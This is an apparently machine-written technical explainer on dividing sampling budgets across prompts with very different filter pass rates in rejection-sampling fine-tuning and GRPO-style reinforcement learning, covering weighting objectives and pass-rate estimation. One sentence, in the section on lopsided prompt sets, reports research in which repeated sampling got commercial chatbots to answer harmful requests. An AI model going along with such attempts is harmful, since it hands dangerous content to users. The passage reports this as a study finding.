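# Allocating sample budgets across prompts with very different filter pass rates

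## Why equal sample counts produce unequal training data

Developers often train large language models on text that a language model wrote. A model answers each prompt several times, an automatic test discards the poor answers, and training continues on the rest. This saves people from writing the answers by hand, and it works best in areas such as mathematics and programming, where software can check a result. Generating a response takes the same computing time whether or not it passes the test, so developers have to decide how many responses to generate for each prompt. They usually generate the same number for every prompt. When prompts differ greatly in difficulty, this produces a training set made up mostly of answers to the easy ones.

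### The pipeline and its vocabulary

A run starts from a set of prompts, often the same ones that an earlier stage of training used. The current model generates several responses to each prompt. The temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word, is set above zero because otherwise every response to a prompt would be the same. The sample budget covers these unfiltered responses, called raw samples. Lambert (2026) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training after the initial pretraining stage, that successful practice uses 10 to 30 or more raw samples per prompt.

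A filter then accepts or rejects each raw sample. It may compare the final answer with a known one, run a program against unit tests, require a minimum score from a reward model (a network that predicts which responses people prefer), or use another language model as a judge. Raw samples that pass are called accepted responses. Filters make mistakes, and the kind that harms training is the false acceptance, a response that passes although it lacks the quality the filter is meant to test. For example, a solution to a mathematics problem can reach the right number by bad reasoning and still pass an answer checker.

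If the final training step is ordinary supervised training on the accepted responses, the whole procedure is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) describes the standard version in mathematics, which draws K solutions to a problem and keeps only those with the correct final answer. The name comes from computational statistics, where one samples from a difficult distribution by drawing from an easier one and rejecting the draws that fail a test.

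Best-of-n is a closely related method. The model draws n responses, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The model stays the same, but selection changes the distribution of responses the user receives. The usual measure of that change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, in nats, from the model's original distribution of responses to the distribution after selection or training. This divergence, called the KL cost, measures selection pressure, which is how strongly sampling and filtering favour the preferred responses on a given prompt.

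Selecting responses by score can produce uneven training data, just as a pass-or-fail filter can. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four scored responses to each. Taking the best response per prompt gives five training examples, one for each prompt. Taking the five best responses overall gives two examples for one prompt and none for another, whose best score of 0.6 is lower than the other prompts' best scores. Every prompt has the same number of responses, so the imbalance comes entirely from holding all prompts to a common standard.

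Reinforcement learning uses the same loop of generating and checking, but it also learns from the failures. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, the model generates a group of G responses to a prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses above the mean more likely and responses below it less likely. If all G rewards are equal, every difference is zero and the prompt supplies no gradient, meaning no direction in which to adjust the model. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026) calls this a zero-variance group.

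An allocation rule sets how many raw samples to draw for each prompt. The simplest rule, equal allocation, draws the same number for every prompt. Other rules set a quota of accepted responses for each prompt and continue sampling until the prompt meets its quota or reaches a per-prompt cap on raw samples.

### What the pass rate determines

The pass rate, p, is the probability that the filter accepts one response sampled from the current model for a given prompt. It depends on the prompt, the model, the sampling settings and the filter. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured how much temperature alone can change it, typically drawing 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. On almost all questions, the model either succeeded every time at temperature zero and less often as the temperature rose, or failed every time at zero, improved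 up to some best temperature and then declined. A question with a pass rate of zero at one temperature may therefore be solvable at another.

If the settings are fixed and the samples are independent, a prompt with pass rate p yields np accepted responses on average from n raw samples. The chance that all n are rejected is (1 − p)^n. Getting the first accepted response takes 1/p raw samples on average.

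At p = 0.005, the expected wait for a first success is 200 samples, but this is an average over a very skewed distribution, and there is still a 37% chance of having no successes after 200 samples. Orly and colleagues define a question's hardness as the number of samples that gives a 1 − 1/e (about 63%) chance of at least one success. That number is exactly −1/ln(1 − p), which is almost the same as 1/p for small p (199.5 against 200 here).

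In GRPO, a group produces no gradient when all its responses receive the same reward. With pass-or-fail rewards and a pass rate of p, all G responses pass with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so a group has zero variance with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. *Follow the Mixed Groups* (2026) calculates that a group of eight has at least a one-half chance of containing both passes and failures for any pass rate between about 0.08 and 0.92. This chance drops quickly outside that range and is zero at p = 0 for any group size, so no way of sampling can produce a gradient there.

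### Four prompts and 256 samples

If four prompts with pass rates of 0.8, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.005 share a budget of 256 raw samples, equal allocation gives each prompt 64.

| Pass rate | Expected accepted responses | Share of expected total | Chance of none | Expected wait for the first | Zero-variance chance, group of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 51.2 | 75.8% | practically nil | 1.25 | 16.8% |
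| 0.2 | 12.8 | 19.0% | under one in a million | 5 | 16.8% |
| 0.05 | 3.2 | 4.7% | 3.8% | 20 | 66.3% |
| 0.005 | 0.32 | 0.5% | 72.6% | 200 | 96.1% |

The budget produces about 67.5 accepted responses, and three quarters of them answer the easiest prompt. About 73% of the time, the hardest prompt yields no accepted responses. On average, the training data contains 160 answers to the easiest prompt for every answer to the hardest, which is the ratio of the two pass rates.

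A larger budget does not fix this imbalance. Under equal allocation, each prompt's share of the expected total is its pass rate divided by the sum of all the pass rates, so the number of samples per prompt, n, cancels out. Raising n to 640 would improve coverage, since the hardest prompt would have only a 4% chance of producing no accepted responses. But the easiest prompt would have 512 expected accepted responses and the hardest 3.2, the same ratio as before.

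Fine-tuning and GRPO also waste different samples. The prompts with pass rates of 0.8 and 0.2 are equally likely to produce a zero-variance group in GRPO, because the formula is symmetric in success and failure, but the first yields four times as much fine-tuning data as the second. A prompt that the model always solves yields the most accepted responses per sample for rejection-sampling fine-tuning, but provides no learning signal in GRPO. The right division of a budget therefore depends on the training method as well as the pass rates.

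Real prompt sets can be more lopsided than the worked set. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined the open Pythia models on 128 competition mathematics problems from the MATH benchmark. On each problem, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as (1 − p)^n predicts. Across problems, however, single-attempt success rates had a long tail towards zero, and those few nearly impossible problems dominated the average failure rate once the number of attempts grew large. They found similar tails when trying to make commercial chatbots answer harmful requests, a very different task. Llama 3 8B was the exception, since it complied with every request at least once within the sampling budget and showed no such tail. The spread therefore depends on both the model and the prompts, so a developer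 cannot assume that the spread measured for one model will hold for another.

### Several filters at once

Many pipelines apply multiple filters and keep only responses that pass all of them. A coding pipeline might require that a program pass its tests, follow a style guide and pass a judge model's review. If the filters act independently on a given prompt, the overall pass rate is the product of the separate rates, p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k.

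A prompt's overall pass rate is the product of its pass rates on each filter, so adding a filter can only lower the overall rate or leave it unchanged. Adding filters also widens the ratio between prompts' pass rates. Suppose every filter passes 90% of the responses to an easy prompt and 30% of the responses to a hard one. With one filter, the easy prompt's pass rate is 3 times the hard prompt's. With three independent filters, the pass rates are 0.729 and 0.027, a ratio of 27. In general, if the ratio is r on every filter, it becomes r^k on k independent filters, so a moderate difference on one filter can become a hundredfold difference across several.

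Correlation between filters changes the arithmetic. The rule that always holds is to multiply the rate of one filter by the rate of the next among the responses that the earlier one accepted. For two filters this comes to

p₁p₂ + φ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)),

where φ is the correlation between passing one and passing the other. On the hard prompt above, two independent filters leave 0.09. If φ is 0.5 they leave 0.195, and if the filters agree perfectly they leave 0.3, at which point the extra filter does no work. Positive correlation also softens the spread: at φ = 0.5 on both prompts, the easy one keeps an advantage of about 4.4 to 1 where independence would have made it 9 to 1. Filters that pull against each other, say one for brevity and one for fully written-out steps, have negative correlation and leave less than the product.

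Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on prompts that imposed up to twelve constraints from a pool of 36 types. A deterministic program checked each constraint. Failures on different constraints were nearly independent, with a mean correlation of 0.067, except when two checks depended on the same feature of the text. For example, two checks that both depended on the number of sentences had a correlation of about 0.5, since one miscount fails both. Vasileva's figures cover only mechanical checks of form, and the verdicts of two judge models with similar training might be much more correlated.

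Her results also show why pass rates have to be multiplied prompt by prompt, before averaging. With eight constraints, models met a single constraint about 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time, whereas 0.41 to the eighth power is under 0.1%. Those rates are averages over strong and weak models and over easy and hard prompts, and averaging alone can produce a gap this large. If half of a prompt set passes each of eight independent filters at 0.8 and the other half at 0.02, the average single rate is 0.41, but 8.4% of responses pass all eight, nearly all of them from the easy half.

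Multiplying separate filters' pass rates to estimate how many samples survive all of them requires rates measured on samples from the same prompt. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten instructions at a time. When they multiplied success rates measured with each instruction alone, the prediction for all ten was off by 0.34 on average. Using rates measured with the other instructions present reduced the error to 0.02. Adding an instruction to a prompt makes the others harder to follow, but adding a filter after generation cannot have this effect. If the prompt states what the filters require, however, the same problem arises, and the safest course is to run all the filters on one batch of raw samples and count the survivors.

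Judge models show the same shrinkage in practice. In *Learning What to Fail On* (2026), a study of data curation for a language-inference task, a single judge kept 16,147 examples. Requiring a second judge to agree left 9,312 (58%), and requiring a third left 6,438 (69% of the 9,312). Examples that all three judges accept may well be better, but a sample budget set for one judge will yield too few examples with three.

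### The imbalance in a published dataset

The best-known measurement of the problem comes from *DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which analyzed part of MetaMathQA, a popular mathematics training set with responses from GPT-3.5. For this part, the makers of MetaMathQA had sampled answers to the MATH training questions and kept the correct ones. MATH suits this analysis because human annotators graded its questions from Level 1 to Level 5, the hardest. Level 5 has the most questions in the original training set, but 51.1% of them had no accepted response in the filtered data, and the level supplied only 10.5% of all responses.

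Tong and colleagues attribute this bias mainly to sampling the same number of responses for every question. They report a milder bias on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, which fits this explanation because most of its questions have high, similar pass rates. The missing questions were not necessarily out of reach. With more than 100 tries per question, a model of only 7 billion parameters found at least one correct answer to 90% of a 500-question sample of MATH's test set. To correct the bias, Tong and colleagues kept sampling hard questions until they had enough correct answers. The percentages come from an old model, and a current one would solve far more of MATH. But a developer using a current model would also choose harder questions, and the formulas would apply to those in the same way.

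The skew can grow when a model trains on its own accepted responses and then generates the next batch. In *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025) followed this loop for five rounds in models that answer questions about images. The original questions were spread evenly over five levels of difficulty, but just over half of the self-generated examples came from the easiest level and almost none came from the hardest. Over the rounds, questions that the model always answered correctly made up a growing share of the data, while the share of questions it answered correctly a quarter of the time shrank. *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (2024) had already described this drift in language models. Drawing more samples for every question helped only at the start. The model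 with 16 samples per question scored 3.89 points higher than the model with four after one round, but 0.39 points lower after five.

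## Choosing which prompts should count most

Drawing extra samples for hard questions, as Tong and colleagues did, changes both the make-up of a training set and what training on it maximizes. Suppose training could raise either one prompt's pass rate from 0.4 to 0.8 or another's from 0.005 to 0.01. If the goal is the highest average pass rate, the first improvement counts 80 times as much as the second. If the goal is the highest average logarithm of the pass rate, they count equally, because each is a doubling. Any combination of sample counts and loss weights determines how much improvement on one prompt counts relative to another, even if the developer never chose that ratio.

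### From accepted responses to an objective

These objectives average f(p) over prompts, where p is a prompt's pass rate and f is an increasing function. By the chain rule, each prompt contributes f′(p)∇p to the gradient, where ∇p is the gradient of its pass rate with respect to the model's parameters and f′(p) is its weight. If f(p) = p, every prompt has weight 1. If f(p) = log p, the weight is 1/p, so a prompt with a pass rate of 0.005 has 160 times the weight of one with a pass rate of 0.8. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, showed that several popular algorithms with pass-or-fail rewards fit this form and differ in their choice of f.

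The f for rejection-sampling fine-tuning follows from the gradient of the pass rate p. Let π(y) be the probability that the model gives response y. Supervised training on y moves the parameters along ∇log π(y). The pass rate is the sum of π(y) over all acceptable responses, so its gradient is the sum of π(y)∇log π(y) over the same responses. Dividing this gradient by p gives the average of ∇log π(y) over accepted responses. Training on an accepted response therefore moves the parameters, on average, along ∇p/p, which is the gradient of log p.

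If a developer draws n raw samples for each prompt and trains on all the accepted responses together, a prompt with pass rate p supplies np accepted responses on average. Each contributes ∇p/p to the gradient on average, for a total of n∇p. The pass rate cancels, so every prompt has the same weight and training follows the gradient of the average pass rate. The 160-to-1 imbalance in the worked set is therefore the right mixture for this objective.

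The result changes if the developer averages the loss within each prompt before averaging over prompts, or gives every prompt the same quota of accepted responses. Each prompt then contributes ∇p/p, so training maximizes the average of log p. Davis and Recht prove that sampling until a prompt has B correct responses, then averaging over them, gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of log p for any B. Capping the number of samples would bias the estimate, because some prompts would reach the cap before they had B correct responses.

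For a fixed dataset, both results hold exactly only at the parameters of the model that generated the samples. The first update changes the pass rates, but a pooled dataset still weights prompts by the old ones. With equal quotas, the average log-probability of the accepted responses is a lower bound on log p, up to a constant, and is exact only at the starting parameters. Reinforcement learning avoids the problem by drawing new samples at each step, whereas fine-tuning for several epochs on one batch moves steadily away from the stated objective.

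### How the number of samples limits the weight

With N raw samples per prompt, averaging over the accepted responses gives ∇p/p in expectation if there is at least one, and nothing otherwise. The chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^N, so the expected weight on ∇p is

(1 − (1 − p)^N) / p.

This equals 1 + (1 − p) + … + (1 − p)^(N−1), a sum of N terms that are each at most 1, so the weight cannot exceed N, however hard the prompt is. The table compares it with the exact weight 1/p and with two others discussed below. Only the ratios within a column matter, because the learning rate sets the overall scale.

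| Pass rate | Average pass rate | Average log p, N = 8 | Average log p, N = 64 | Average log p, exact | Square root of p | GRPO, large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 5 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 6.7 | 19.2 | 20 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 7.9 | 54.9 | 200 | 14.1 | 14.2 |

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) expresses the same limit through pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples passes. The gradient of log p is the sum, over all k, of the gradient of pass@k divided by k, and N samples recover exactly the first N terms. A single sample gives the ordinary pass-rate objective. Adding samples brings the objective closer to log p as well as reducing noise, whereas in most estimators extra samples only reduce noise.

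Unequal sample counts therefore change the prompts' weights in the objective by different amounts. If a developer gives eight of the worked set's 256 samples to each of the three easier prompts and the remaining 232 to the hardest, the hardest prompt's weight rises from 54.9 to about 137. The weight of the prompt with pass rate 0.05 falls from 19.2 to 6.7, even though the developer never decided that it should count less.

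Whether this happens depends on the divisor. If the code sums over accepted responses without dividing, a prompt's weight is its sample count, n. If it divides by the number of accepted responses, the formula above applies. If it divides by the number of raw samples, n affects only the gradient's noise, not its expected value, as *Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) points out. Two pipelines with the same allocation rule can therefore optimize different objectives, so identifying the objective requires reading both the loss function and the sampling code.

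### How GRPO and the power family weight prompts

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which for pass-or-fail rewards is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the prompt's pass rate. In large groups, this gives each prompt a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)), which Davis and Recht show corresponds to f(p) = 2 arcsin √p. The weight grows as prompts become very hard, though more slowly than 1/p, and also as they become very easy.

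The weights differ much less when groups are small. Davis and Recht also give a formula for finite groups. For groups of eight, it gives weights of 2.1, 2.1, 2.5 and 2.6 for the worked set, ignoring the small constant that implementations add to the standard deviation. The hardest prompt has only about 1.25 times the weight of the easiest, so GRPO at this group size behaves much like the plain pass-rate objective.

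GRPO's weight on ∇p grows as p falls, yet some papers describe GRPO as neglecting hard prompts because they also count the size of ∇p, which is small for those prompts. ∇p equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the average gradient from accepted responses and the average from rejected ones. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) includes the factor p(1 − p) in its "effective weight". The effective weight is √(p(1 − p)) for GRPO, which peaks at a pass rate of one half, and 1 − p for log p. The hardest prompt in the worked set then has an effective weight of 0.005 under the pass-rate objective, 0.07 under GRPO and 0.995 under log p.

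Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, studies weights of the form p^(−γ), which allow a continuous choice between these objectives. Setting γ to 0 makes the objective the average pass rate, 0.5 makes it the square root of p, and 1 makes it log p. Values above 1 favour hard prompts even more. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) uses a temperature parameter to cover much of the range between weight 1 and weight 1/p.

Zheng argues that log p is a reference point in this family but not necessarily its best member. If one response in a group of eight passes, the update is that response's gradient multiplied by a scale of 0.125 at γ = 0, about 0.39 at γ = 0.5, 1 at γ = 1 and 4.5 at γ = 2. If all eight pass, the scale is 1 at every γ. Noise grows with the square of the scale. The best γ depends on this noise, the evaluation metric and how readily each prompt's pass rate responds to training. Zheng supports the argument with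 derivations and a stylized example but doesn't train any models.

### Putting the weight into the samples or the loss

Once a developer has chosen f, the weight f′(p) can go into the sample count, the loss, or both. Xiong and colleagues call weighting through the sample count implicit and weighting through the loss explicit. The two weights must multiply to f′(p), and the loss must add up the samples without dividing by each prompt's count. Trimming every prompt to the same number of responses after sampling removes the implicit weight, so the loss must then restore it.

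For log p, purely implicit weighting makes the sample counts proportional to 1/p. In the worked set, the four prompts get about 1.4, 5.7, 22.6 and 226 of the 256 samples, so the last prompt takes 88% of the budget. The expected number of accepted responses is 1.13 for every prompt. When Xiong and colleagues tried this rule, failures on hard prompts dominated the batches, and they judged it too aggressive. Their hybrid makes the counts proportional to 1/√p and multiplies the loss by another 1/√p. This split also resembles the rules for minimizing gradient noise. The counts become 13, 26, 52 and 165, with 10.4, 5.2, 2.6 and 0.8 expected accepted responses.

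Purely explicit weighting draws the same number of samples for every prompt and multiplies the loss by 1/p. This cannot help a prompt with no accepted response, because there is no loss to multiply. The hardest prompt in the worked set usually has no accepted response after eight samples, so it is missing from a dataset that the developer samples only once.

Repeated sampling has limited benefit. If the developer knew p exactly, a weight of 200 would be right on average over many training steps, but it would produce rare, very large updates. The estimate of p often comes from the same N samples. If K of them pass, the estimated weight is N/K, and multiplying by it has the same effect as dividing by the number of accepted responses. The expected weight is again (1 − (1 − p)^N)/p, which is 7.9 for this prompt instead of the intended 200, and only more samples can raise it.

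Reinforcement learning can also use rejected responses. One scheme that Heckel and colleagues tested makes every response in an all-failure group less likely. This moves the model away from those particular failures but provides no example of a success. Tajwar and colleagues exclude such groups from their practical algorithm because training worked better without them. Leaving them out removes one term from the sum, so the formula applies with N − 1 in place of N, and the hardest prompt's weight at N = 8 falls from 7.9 to 6.9.

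### Log-likelihood or the plain pass rate

Tajwar and colleagues argue for log p by analogy with supervised learning, where a classifier is normally trained to maximize the log-probability of the correct label. A language model that reasons before answering also assigns some probability to the correct final answer, but developers cannot differentiate through the sampled reasoning, so they use reinforcement learning. On this view, maximizing the average pass rate is a workaround that keeps only the first term in the series expansion of the log-likelihood. Their method, MaxRL, recovers more terms by dividing by the number of successes.

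They first tested MaxRL by training an image classifier from scratch on ImageNet, where they could compare it with exact log-likelihood training. They treated each sampled label as a response that passes if it is correct. The initial pass rate was about 0.001. Plain pass-rate training made almost no progress, while MaxRL came close to log-likelihood training with 1,024 or more samples per image. GRPO improved with more samples but stayed behind MaxRL.

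The next two tests used small models. One was a transformer with about 3 million parameters, trained to solve mazes from a set of a million. The other was a 360-million-parameter language model, trained for up to 50 epochs on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Both drew 128 samples per prompt in the comparisons below. The middle row shows results for a method that maximizes pass@16 directly.

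| Method | Maze, pass@1 | Maze, pass@256 | GSM8K, pass@1 | GSM8K, pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.6% | 43.0% | 29.3% | 48.8% |
| Direct pass@16 | 74.5% | 77.9% | 30.7% | 75.9% |
| MaxRL | 84.4% | 94.3% | 33.2% | 83.4% |

On GSM8K, GRPO reached its best pass@1 after about 10 epochs, and MaxRL overtook it only at around 30. In a separate maze experiment, plain pass-rate training with 128 samples per prompt did worse than MaxRL with four.

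Tajwar and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics prompts, with 16 samples per prompt. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on four benchmarks. With an error-free filter, it needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO to find a correct answer equally often. Given 4,096 attempts at each of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME, the 4-billion-parameter MaxRL model solved 27, while the base model and the GRPO model each solved 23. MaxRL also matched or beat the square-root objective in this setting.

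Davis and Recht had already questioned such transforms, and they see no reason to prefer one to the plain pass rate. Every increasing f has the same maximum if there is only one prompt, or if there are many and the model is flexible enough to reach a pass rate of 1 on all of them. They compare choosing f to choosing between two standard losses for training classifiers, where the better one varies by task. They also object to the likelihood argument, because log p is a true log-likelihood only when there is a single correct response.

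The objection about likelihood is weaker for mathematics. Tajwar and colleagues define the likelihood over final answers and treat the reasoning as hidden, so a problem with one right answer has one right label even if thousands of solutions reach it. An open-ended prompt scored by a judge model has no such label, so log p is just one of several possible transforms.

The argument about a shared maximum holds only if training has no penalty and runs long enough to reach that maximum. Many developers subtract a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the original model, and the choice of f then changes the best achievable result. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) derives this for pass@k, where the penalty has a different effective strength on each prompt. For a general f, the same derivation shows that the original odds of passing are multiplied by exp(f′(p*)/β), where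 p* is the pass rate at the optimum. With β = 0.5, the pass-rate objective raises the hardest prompt in the worked set from 0.005 to 0.036, while log p raises it to 0.41. The easiest prompt ends near 0.97 under both.

Tajwar and colleagues used no KL penalty in their language-model runs, so their gains must come from the path that training takes. Consistent with this, MaxRL beat plain pass-rate training at pass@1, the quantity that plain training maximizes, and beat direct pass@16 training at pass@16. These results support training on log p even for a developer who cares only about the average pass rate, but they do not show that log p is the right measure of success. They also fit Davis and Recht's remark that f may affect the dynamics of optimization. Some of the gap may come from update size, because the maze and language-model comparisons used one learning rate for all objectives. Zheng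 warns that in such comparisons a larger effective step can look like a better objective.

Experiments by Heckel and colleagues suggest that the choice of weights matters more when a model starts with a low success rate. They trained a 3-billion-parameter base model on arithmetic puzzles, starting from a success rate of about 0.025. With weights close to 1/p, it reached about 0.80, compared with 0.74 for GRPO and for plain pass-rate training. All the methods performed alike until about 0.74, after which only those that favoured hard prompts kept improving. The weighting made no meaningful difference for two models that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning and started at success rates of 0.3 and 0.4. *ANCORA* (2026) likewise reports no large or consistent difference between dividing by the mean and by the standard deviation, though only from exploratory runs.

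The plain pass rate is a reasonable default when most prompts have moderate pass rates. If many prompts have pass rates of a few percent or less, the evidence favours log p or something close to it, with enough samples on those prompts for the weight to take effect. That evidence comes from reinforcement learning with fresh samples at every step, so it applies less directly to fine-tuning on a dataset sampled once.

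## Estimating each prompt's pass rate

Most of the weights and allocation rules above depend on p, which a developer can estimate only by sampling. The standard error of a pass rate measured on n raw samples, as a fraction of p, is √((1 − p)/(np)), so hard prompts need the most samples. Reducing it to 25% takes 4 samples at a pass rate of 0.8 and 3,184 at 0.005, more than twelve times the budget of the worked set. Practical methods therefore supplement a few samples of each prompt with older results, results from other prompts, or an assumption about the prompt set as a whole.

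### Reusing earlier results

The estimate that takes the least compute is the pass rate last observed on the same prompt. *Knapsack RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) draws eight samples for every prompt in the first epoch, then sets each prompt's budget from its result in the previous epoch. This requires no extra generation, but the estimates are old because, with 17,917 prompts and 256 prompts per update, about 70 updates pass before training returns to a prompt. Many estimates are also exactly zero. In the first epoch of an ordinary GRPO run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of prompts that failed all eight times peaked near 95%. *Knapsack RL* uses separate rules for prompts that always passed or never passed. Those that always passed get a small minimum, such as two samples, and those that never passed share whatever budget remains.

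Xiong and colleagues keep a longer record. Each time training returns to a prompt, they multiply its old counts by a discount factor λ between 0 and 1, then add the new results. If T is the discounted number of samples, S the discounted number of passes, and the latest n samples include k passes, the update is

T ← λT + n,  S ← λS + k,  p̂ = (S + α)/(T + α + β).

The constants α and β come from a Beta prior, the distribution of pass rates assumed before any sampling. They act like α imaginary passes and β imaginary failures.

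A larger λ makes the estimate less noisy but bases it on older evidence. With eight samples per visit, the record eventually has the weight of about 16 samples at λ = 0.5 and 80 at λ = 0.9. The average age of that evidence is λ/(1 − λ) visits, which is one visit at λ = 0.5 and nine at λ = 0.9. At one visit every 70 updates, nine visits is 630 updates. Discounting also limits how low an estimate can fall. With α = β = 1, a prompt that fails every time keeps an estimate of about 0.056 at λ = 0.5 and 0.012 at λ = 0.9. Xiong and colleagues want the estimate to stay above zero so that training never permanently drops a prompt, but a floor of 0.056 also obscures the difference between pass rates of 0.05 and 0.005.

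*Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025) also describes a discounted Beta distribution for each prompt, but its method, MoPPS, draws a random value from the distribution instead of using the mean. After eight failures starting from α = β = 1, the draw exceeds 0.3 about 4% of the time, so MoPPS occasionally retries a prompt that it would skip if it used the mean.

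Old results go out of date faster in some training runs than in others. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on 1,023 problems from MATH. The average pass rate on 156 hard prompts that earlier researchers had labelled unlearnable rose by 0.12 to 0.13 within 120 updates, so an estimate from the start of training would have been badly wrong by the end. In one of Koyluoglu's settings, by contrast, the pass rate on prompts that the untrained model had solved four times out of eight rose only from 0.51 to 0.58 over 500 updates. A developer can measure the drift by resampling a fixed set of prompts at intervals, and choose λ accordingly.

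### Sharing results between prompts

*Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026) notes that if each prompt has a separate estimate, prompts may not share information and the estimates may lag behind the model as it changes. Both problems are worst when training rarely returns to a prompt. In Koyluoglu's runs of 250 updates, the average prompt came up between 0.03 and 0.21 times, so most separate estimates would have had no data.

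*Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) predicts a prompt's pass rate from results on similar prompts. A small language model converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for similar texts. Each prompt also has a score, which a logistic function converts into a predicted pass rate that starts at 0.5. After each batch, the method resets the scores of the sampled prompts to match their observed pass rates. It then adjusts the other scores by Gaussian process regression, which moves a prompt's score most when its embedding is close to those of the sampled prompts.

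The whole procedure, including allocation, added 1.12% to training time for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.83% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Nguyen and colleagues tested the predictions by logging pass rates over 55 updates and predicting those of each next batch. The Gaussian process had a lower mean absolute error than a moving average or ridge regression (a form of linear regression) throughout training, for both models. However, a new observation replaces the prediction for its own prompt. If all eight samples fail, the method sets the prompt's estimated pass rate to a small constant, even if similar prompts pass often. The allocation step also ignores the uncertainty of the predictions.

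Xiong and colleagues suggest another learned predictor, a value network trained to estimate the pass rate from the prompt. They argue that it needs to capture only the relative difficulty of prompts, but note that it adds computation and complexity. They do not report prediction error for the network or for their discounted counts.

Koyluoglu's method instead sorts prompts into bins. The untrained model answers every prompt eight times, and the number of correct answers determines the prompt's bin. All prompts in a bin share one estimate, which every new result from the bin updates. The initial measurement of 37,970 prompts takes 303,760 raw samples, more than nine times as many as the largest 250-update runs generated, although one measurement can serve many runs of the same model. The shared estimate tracks the standard deviation of rewards within a group, which is the same at pass rates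 p and 1 − p, so a rule that divides by p would need to track the bin's average pass rate instead.

Bins give reliable averages but less information about individual prompts. Koyluoglu calculated how much of the variation between estimates came from true differences rather than sampling noise. With the nine bins, true differences accounted for 99.4% of the variation. With a separate estimate for each prompt, they accounted for only 63.4% after one visit to each prompt and 94.5% after ten. When Koyluoglu measured 500 held-out prompts again with 16 samples each, 34% moved to a different bin, but the average standard deviation in each bin changed by at most 0.025.

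### Drawing a pilot batch

A pilot batch is a small number of samples drawn from the current model before the main allocation. It gives up-to-date estimates but requires extra samples throughout training. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (Yao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) repeats the pilot every ten updates. It uses the pilot to estimate each prompt's pass rate and the average gradient size of its accepted responses, then divides the main budget based on both. In one setting, the pilot draws eight samples per prompt and the main budget averages another eight, so half of all samples go to the pilot. The paper measures its speedup in updates, which doesn't account for the pilot samples.

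Larger pilots did not noticeably speed up convergence, so a small pilot may be enough. Pilot size did change where the budget went. Rewards during training were lower than with equal allocation when the pilot used 32 samples per prompt, but higher when it used eight. Yao and colleagues suggest that a larger pilot finds at least one success on more of the hard prompts, which then receive more of the budget. Their rule gives a prompt with one success in eight more samples than most other prompts, but gives none to a prompt with an estimated pass rate of zero. They added this penalty to avoid using samples on prompts that the model cannot solve or that have incorrect reference answers.

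Xiong and colleagues object that a small pilot will almost always find no successes on the hardest prompts. A rule that divides by the estimated pass rate then either fails or assigns those prompts no samples, so training loses the prompts that most need attention. This is true of raw estimates from small pilots. A prior would prevent the division by zero, but it could not show which of the prompts with no successes are solvable.

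A developer can make a pilot less wasteful by training on its samples, provided that the model has not changed since. In the worked set, a pilot of eight samples per prompt would use 32 of the 256. Reuse recovers most of these but not all, because a rule proportional to 1/p would give the easiest prompt about 1.4 samples in total, and the pilot has already drawn eight.

### When every sample fails

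If n samples all fail, the highest pass rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is about 0.31 for 8 samples and 0.046 for 64. Ruling out pass rates above 0.005 takes 598 consecutive failures. Eight failures in a row could easily come from any of the three harder prompts in the worked set.

Chakma and colleagues excluded 218 prompts that had produced no reward in training runs, but 116 of them passed at least once in a later test with 128 samples each. They also tested whether repeated measurements gave the same set of prompts with pass rates of at most 0.1. Agreement, measured as the number of prompts in both sets divided by the number in either, was only 0.63 to 0.73 with 8 to 16 samples per prompt, and they projected that reaching 0.90 would take 242 samples per prompt. Combining labels from several runs did not solve the problem, because the set contained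 74 or 228 prompts depending on how they combined them. Adding up the passes and failures from all runs avoids this.

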